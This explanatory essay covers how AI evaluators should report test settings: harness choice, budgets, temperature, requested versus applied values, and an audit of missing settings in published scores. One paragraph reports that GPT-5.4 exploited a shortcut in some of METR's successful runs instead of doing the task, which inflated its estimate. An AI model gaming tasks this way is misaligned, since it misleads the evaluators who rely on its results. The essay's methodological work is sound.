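The right settings for a test depend on what the evaluator wants to claim. An estimate of the most a system can do needs a strong harness and a large budget. A comparison of models needs equal conditions, and a claim about ordinary users needs the settings those users have. Readers often can't tell which of these claims a published score supports, because the settings aren't reported. An audit from June 2026 found that 96.5% of public results omitted at least one basic setting.

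### Start from the claim

OpenAI's May 2026 guidance for outside evaluators separates claims about what one system can do from comparisons between systems. To show what a system can do, the evaluator should use the harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably choose. The report should give the tokens, cost and time used, and explain why the setup is a credible test of the claimed ability.

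When models are compared, OpenAI wants the tasks, scoring and budget to stay fixed. Every model should run in the same harness, or in the same set of harnesses chosen in advance. If each system ran in a setup tuned for it, the report should say that it compares whole systems.

A third kind of claim, about what a typical user gets, has to come from testing the product with its default settings. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation department (ISED), asks evaluators to state whose use a test represents, such as a typical user's, an expert's or a malicious user's.

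| Claim | Settings | Evidence to report |
|---|---|---|
| The most a system can do | Strongest available harness and tools, the best thinking level for the task, a large budget | Settings tried and discarded, tokens and cost, whether the score was still rising at the limit |
| Which of two models is better | Same tasks, grader, tools and budget, in the same harness or set of harnesses | Full settings for both models, every harness used, the uncertainty of the difference |
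| What an ordinary user gets | The app, with its default thinking level, memory and search | Product, subscription, date, location, and what each default was |

Showing that a model has an ability requires different settings from showing that it lacks one. If a model breaks into a simulated network once without cheating, it has the ability, even if the harness was crude. If it fails, that is little evidence that it lacks the ability unless the evaluator tried hard to help it succeed.

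The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) recommends splitting the questions into separate sets, so that settings that do well by chance don't inflate the score. The evaluator explores with 2 to 5 questions, tunes the settings on 70% to 80% of the questions, and reports the score on the remaining 20% to 30%. On a short benchmark, this makes the score much less precise. A quarter of GPQA Diamond is about 50 questions, so at 77% accuracy the standard error would double from 3 percentage points to 6. The document calls these shares a rule of thumb, and evaluators can use a smaller share of a large benchmark for tuning.

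"The same budget" also needs a unit, such as tokens or dollars. Suppose one model costs $10 per million tokens and another costs $2. If each gets a million tokens, the second model's run costs a fifth as much. If each gets $10, the second model can use five times as many tokens. Each comparison is fair by its own measure, but they could have different winners. Choosing the grader is simpler, since it should be the same for every model in a comparison.

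### Launch tables that mix claims

*The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) examines the score tables that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI published with new models in one week of September 2026. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, Muse Spark 1.3 had the highest reported score at 75.4%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 74.1%, Gemini 3.8 Flash at 73.7% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 67.4%. These scores don't come from one experiment, so they aren't a reliable ranking of the models.

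Google and Meta said they took many of their competitors' scores from public leaderboards and other companies' announcements. OpenAI's table repeats whole sequences of figures from Anthropic's, which Marie considers strong evidence of copying. Marie doesn't object to reusing a score if the source is clear and the setup is the same. But a company may give its new model the latest harness and the highest thinking level, then set the result beside older scores that its competitors got with less effort. The table then shows the new model at its best and the others below theirs.

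The scores for AutomationBench, which tests the automation of work in business software, show how far apart two setups can be:

| Model | Anthropic's table | Meta's table |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 46.7% |

Opus 5 leads in both tables, but someone who took Sol's score from Meta and Opus 5's from Anthropic would conclude that Sol was ahead by almost 20 points. Marie suggests that the companies used different benchmark versions, harnesses, tools, budgets or scoring rules. Readers can't tell which of these differed from the published figures alone.

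### Should every model run in the same harness?

In *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) call for one shared framework for comparing models. It would fix the harness and the test environment but let each benchmark keep its own tasks and tools. Developers could still build whatever products they liked. The framework would have numbered versions, and nobody would directly compare scores from different versions.

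Zhu and colleagues base their case on details unrelated to a model's ability. If a model writes a tool call with a misplaced comma, a strict harness records a failure, while a lenient one repairs the call and continues. The standard prompt in one tool-use benchmark has about 200 words, while the one in smolagents, an open-source library for building agents, has about 2,000, including worked examples and a planning procedure. They compare their proposal to tests of graphics chips, in which every chip runs on the same platform with the same driver.

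The strongest objection to a shared harness is that it favors the models that suit it. Developers train models to work in particular harnesses, so a model, unlike a chip, can lose points because it wasn't trained for the harness used in the test. Zhu and colleagues recommend smolagents as the reference harness and cite the Holistic Agent Leaderboard as proof that this is feasible. But in one test, o3 fixed none of the software bugs in that leaderboard's general-purpose harness, which is built on smolagents, compared with 46% in a specialized harness.

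They also say that researchers who prefer their own harness can get directly comparable scores by keeping the same model interface, tool handling and memory format. This conflicts with the example they give, because a 200-word prompt and a 2,000-word prompt could both meet those conditions.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* asks for disclosure instead of uniformity. Each result would come with a "Harness Card" describing seven layers:

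- Execution: where the agent runs, and its step and task budgets
- Tools: which ones it has, how the harness describes them, and how it reports errors
- Context: how much the model can see, and what the harness compresses, retrieves or remembers
- Scheduling: the control loop and the rules for retries
- Observability: what the harness logs
- Verification: how it checks the model's output
- Governance: what the agent may do without a person's approval

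According to the paper, a comparison is valid if the evaluator ran all the models in one harness, or ran every model in several harnesses and reported how much the choice of harness affected the results.

Disclosure can help readers spot an unfair comparison, but they still won't know what a fair one would have shown. It also doesn't stop someone from picking the harness that gives their model the best score, as the paper concedes. Suppose a company tries ten equally good harnesses, and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest score will be about 4.6 points too high on average. The company could publish a perfect Harness Card for that run and still mislead readers unless it also listed the other nine.

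OpenAI's request for a baseline run in Codex makes sense for a claim about the most a model can do. The evaluator can report whichever harness gives the better result, which avoids an underestimate if Codex does better. But OpenAI also suggests Codex CLI, the command-line version, as a possible shared harness for comparing coding agents from different companies.

Zhu and colleagues reasonably object that a company tunes its own agent for its own models, so a competitor's score in that agent partly measures how well the model works with software made for another one. They add that such products tend to be closed-source, though Codex CLI is open-source. The results so far are mixed. In the *When Agents Fail* experiment, Codex CLI ranged from the best harness to the worst, depending on the model and the benchmark.

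Much of this disagreement disappears once the evaluator decides what to claim. For estimating what one system can do, it makes sense to use at least the developer's own harness, as long as models from other companies get the same treatment. For comparing models, it seems better to choose a few harnesses in advance and report every result than to use only one. If the ranking is the same in all of them, it probably doesn't depend on the harness, and if it changes, readers need to know that. Both OpenAI and the disclosure paper accept this design. Its main drawback is that two harnesses take roughly twice as many runs as one.

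### Requested, applied and default values

A useful record lists the value the evaluator requested separately from the value in force during the test, because some providers accept a temperature and then ignore it. If the evaluator didn't request a value, the record should include that fact and the default at the time, since the vendor may change the default before anyone repeats the test. An evaluator who couldn't check a setting can record it as "unknown" so that readers don't rely on it.

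Evaluators can find many of the applied values in their logs. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends keeping every input and output, including those of any model used as a judge, along with the model version, the provider, the exact version of the code and all the settings. Each log should also be labeled as debugging, tuning or the final test, so that no one later mistakes a trial run for a result.

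The record should include runs that failed and runs that the evaluator disqualified. OpenAI gives an example from METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete by how long the tasks take people. The first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that in some of the successful runs, the model had exploited a shortcut instead of doing the task. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. A reader who saw only one of these estimates wouldn't know how much it depended on the reviewers' judgment.

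ISED advises evaluators to withhold from publication working attack methods, questions about weapons, and part of any test set that developers might train on. Evaluators can still publish a general description of this material and share more with governments or the developer. ISED also advises them to disclose any relationship with the company whose model they test.

### A record for an invented test

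Suppose an evaluator wants to know which of two invented models, Larch 2 and Alder 5, is better at answering 300 questions about tax rules. This is the record for Larch 2:

| Field | Requested | Applied |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Comparison under equal conditions | See below |
| Model version | "larch-2", a name that points to the latest version | Version of November 4, 2026, named in every response |
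| Dates | November 20 and 21, 2026 | Same |
| App or API | API, through an intermediary | Same |
| Provider | Nothing; by default, the intermediary picks the cheapest | Provider B for all 300 questions |
| Harness | The evaluator's own, version 1.3 | Same, code published |
| Temperature | 0 | Unknown; in a check, answers varied as much at 0 as at 1 |
| Top-p | Nothing; the default isn't published | Unknown |
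| Thinking level | Nothing; the default is medium | Medium, with an average of 6,100 reasoning tokens |
| Output limit | 64,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens; 18 replies stopped at exactly that length |
| Time limit | 10 minutes per question | Same; no run reached it |
| Attempts | 1 per question, with up to 2 retries after a server error | 300 attempts and 5 retries |
| Tools and search | Optional web search, with the test's own site blocked | The model searched on 212 questions |
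| Context | Keep the full history and private reasoning | Same; nothing was long enough for compaction |
| Saved memory | None | None |
| Instructions | A system prompt of 41 words, text attached | Sent as written; unknown whether the intermediary added anything |
| Grader | A named version of another model, prompt attached | Agreed with human graders on 47 of 50 sampled answers |
| Failed runs | Count as wrong | 18 unfinished replies, no refusals, no lasting server errors |
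| Result | – | 216 right, 66 wrong, 18 unfinished |

Larch 2 scored 216 out of 300, or 72%. Alder 5 finished every reply and scored 75%, so it would rank higher in a table with only the two scores.

That conclusion isn't safe. According to the record, the intermediary halved the output limit, and all 18 unfinished replies stopped there. Larch 2 would have scored 78% if it had got all 18 right and 72% if it had got them all wrong, and Alder 5's score is in the middle of that range. The evaluator should correct the limit and run the test again.

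The evaluator wanted to compare the models under equal conditions but left the thinking level at each model's default. Alder 5's default is high, so the conditions weren't equal. The test comes closer to showing what developers get if they call each model without changing its thinking level. Even setting both to high might not equalize the amount of reasoning, so the record should also include the average number of reasoning tokens.

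Anyone who wants to repeat the test also has to request the dated version of the model, because "larch-2" may point to a newer one by then.

### Current practice and official guidance

METR's practice shows how to handle a change of setup. According to OpenAI, METR uses the same tasks, scoring and small set of harnesses for all the models in a batch of estimates. When it expanded its set of tasks and moved from one software framework, Vivaria, to another, Inspect, it announced the change and retested models. The new estimates can be compared with each other, but a difference between a model's old and new estimates can't be attributed to either change alone, because both were made at once.

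Artificial Analysis publishes its rules in advance. For each test in its Intelligence Index, it lists the number of questions, the number of repeats (from one to five), the scoring method, and whether the model gets tools. For the company's separate speed tests, *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* gives a temperature of 0.6 for reasoning models and 0 for others, unless the developer specifies otherwise. Output in these tests is normally capped at 65,536 tokens, or 128,000 on services where models often reason for longer.

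A rule like this helps, but each result still needs its own record, because two reasoning models can run at different temperatures under the same rule if one developer specifies its own value.

Most of the official documents are guidance or drafts:

| Document | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| International Network's best practice document | Completed in July 2026; guidance | Automated tests of language models, mainly of capabilities |
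| NIST AI 800-2 | Draft of January 2026; voluntary | Automated benchmarks for language models and agents |
| NIST AI 300-1 | Draft of July 2026 | Templates for public documentation of AI |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | In use; companies choose whether to sign | Commitments by AI developers, including on how they evaluate models |

The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the first of these as the network's first such guidance. The guidance is specific about settings, but it excludes agents and refers readers to other sources, including the draft NIST AI 800-2. The harness and budget need the most explanation when evaluating agents, so an important part of the guidance still depends on that draft.

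Comments on that draft closed on March 31, 2026, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In early December, NIST's news list included no final version but did include a newer draft on measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks. The other NIST draft in the table is *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026).

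The firmest requirement is in the EU code, whose safety chapter requires model evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. External validity means that the results hold outside the test. Nobody can reproduce a test without knowing its settings, so companies that sign the code have a reason to record them.

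Making a test more externally valid can make it less reproducible, as in the choice between testing through an app and through an API, so a developer may need both kinds of test.

Medical researchers have their own reporting checklists. CHART covers studies of chatbots that give health advice, and MI-CLEAR-LLM covers studies of how accurate language models are in healthcare. Both are guidelines for authors, not legal requirements.

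### How often results come with their settings

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest audit, which combined public results from leaderboards, evaluation software and community contributions, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The audit checked whether each result came with the minimum information needed to run the test again. For an ordinary benchmark, that was only the temperature and the output limit. For agents, it also included the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run.

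| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Results missing at least one of the basic fields | 96.5% of 50,461 |
| Results missing the output limit | 95.6% |
| Results missing the temperature | 93.9% |
| Agent results missing the plan and the limits | 100% |

For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported on, the developers' results included none of the basic fields, while the outsiders' results included 16.6% of them on average.

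These figures probably overstate how often evaluators keep their settings secret. The audit counts a field as missing if its software didn't capture it, even if the original paper gives it in an appendix. The 100% for agents may be partly due to fields that the source databases rarely include. Developers do publish some settings, as Anthropic did for Claude Mythos Preview, and Hochlehnert and colleagues found the settings behind the scores of about twenty small models.

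The audit is better evidence of how little readers can find without searching the original documents. It is also too lenient in one way, because its minimum set doesn't include the thinking level. A result for a current model could therefore pass with one of its most important settings missing.

Missing settings matter less if someone else has run the same test, but that is rare. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Reuel and colleagues found 181 sets of results where several organizations had measured the same thing, and in 94 the scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold. The threshold doesn't account for chance, so some of those gaps may be noise, and readers can't tell which ones without the settings.
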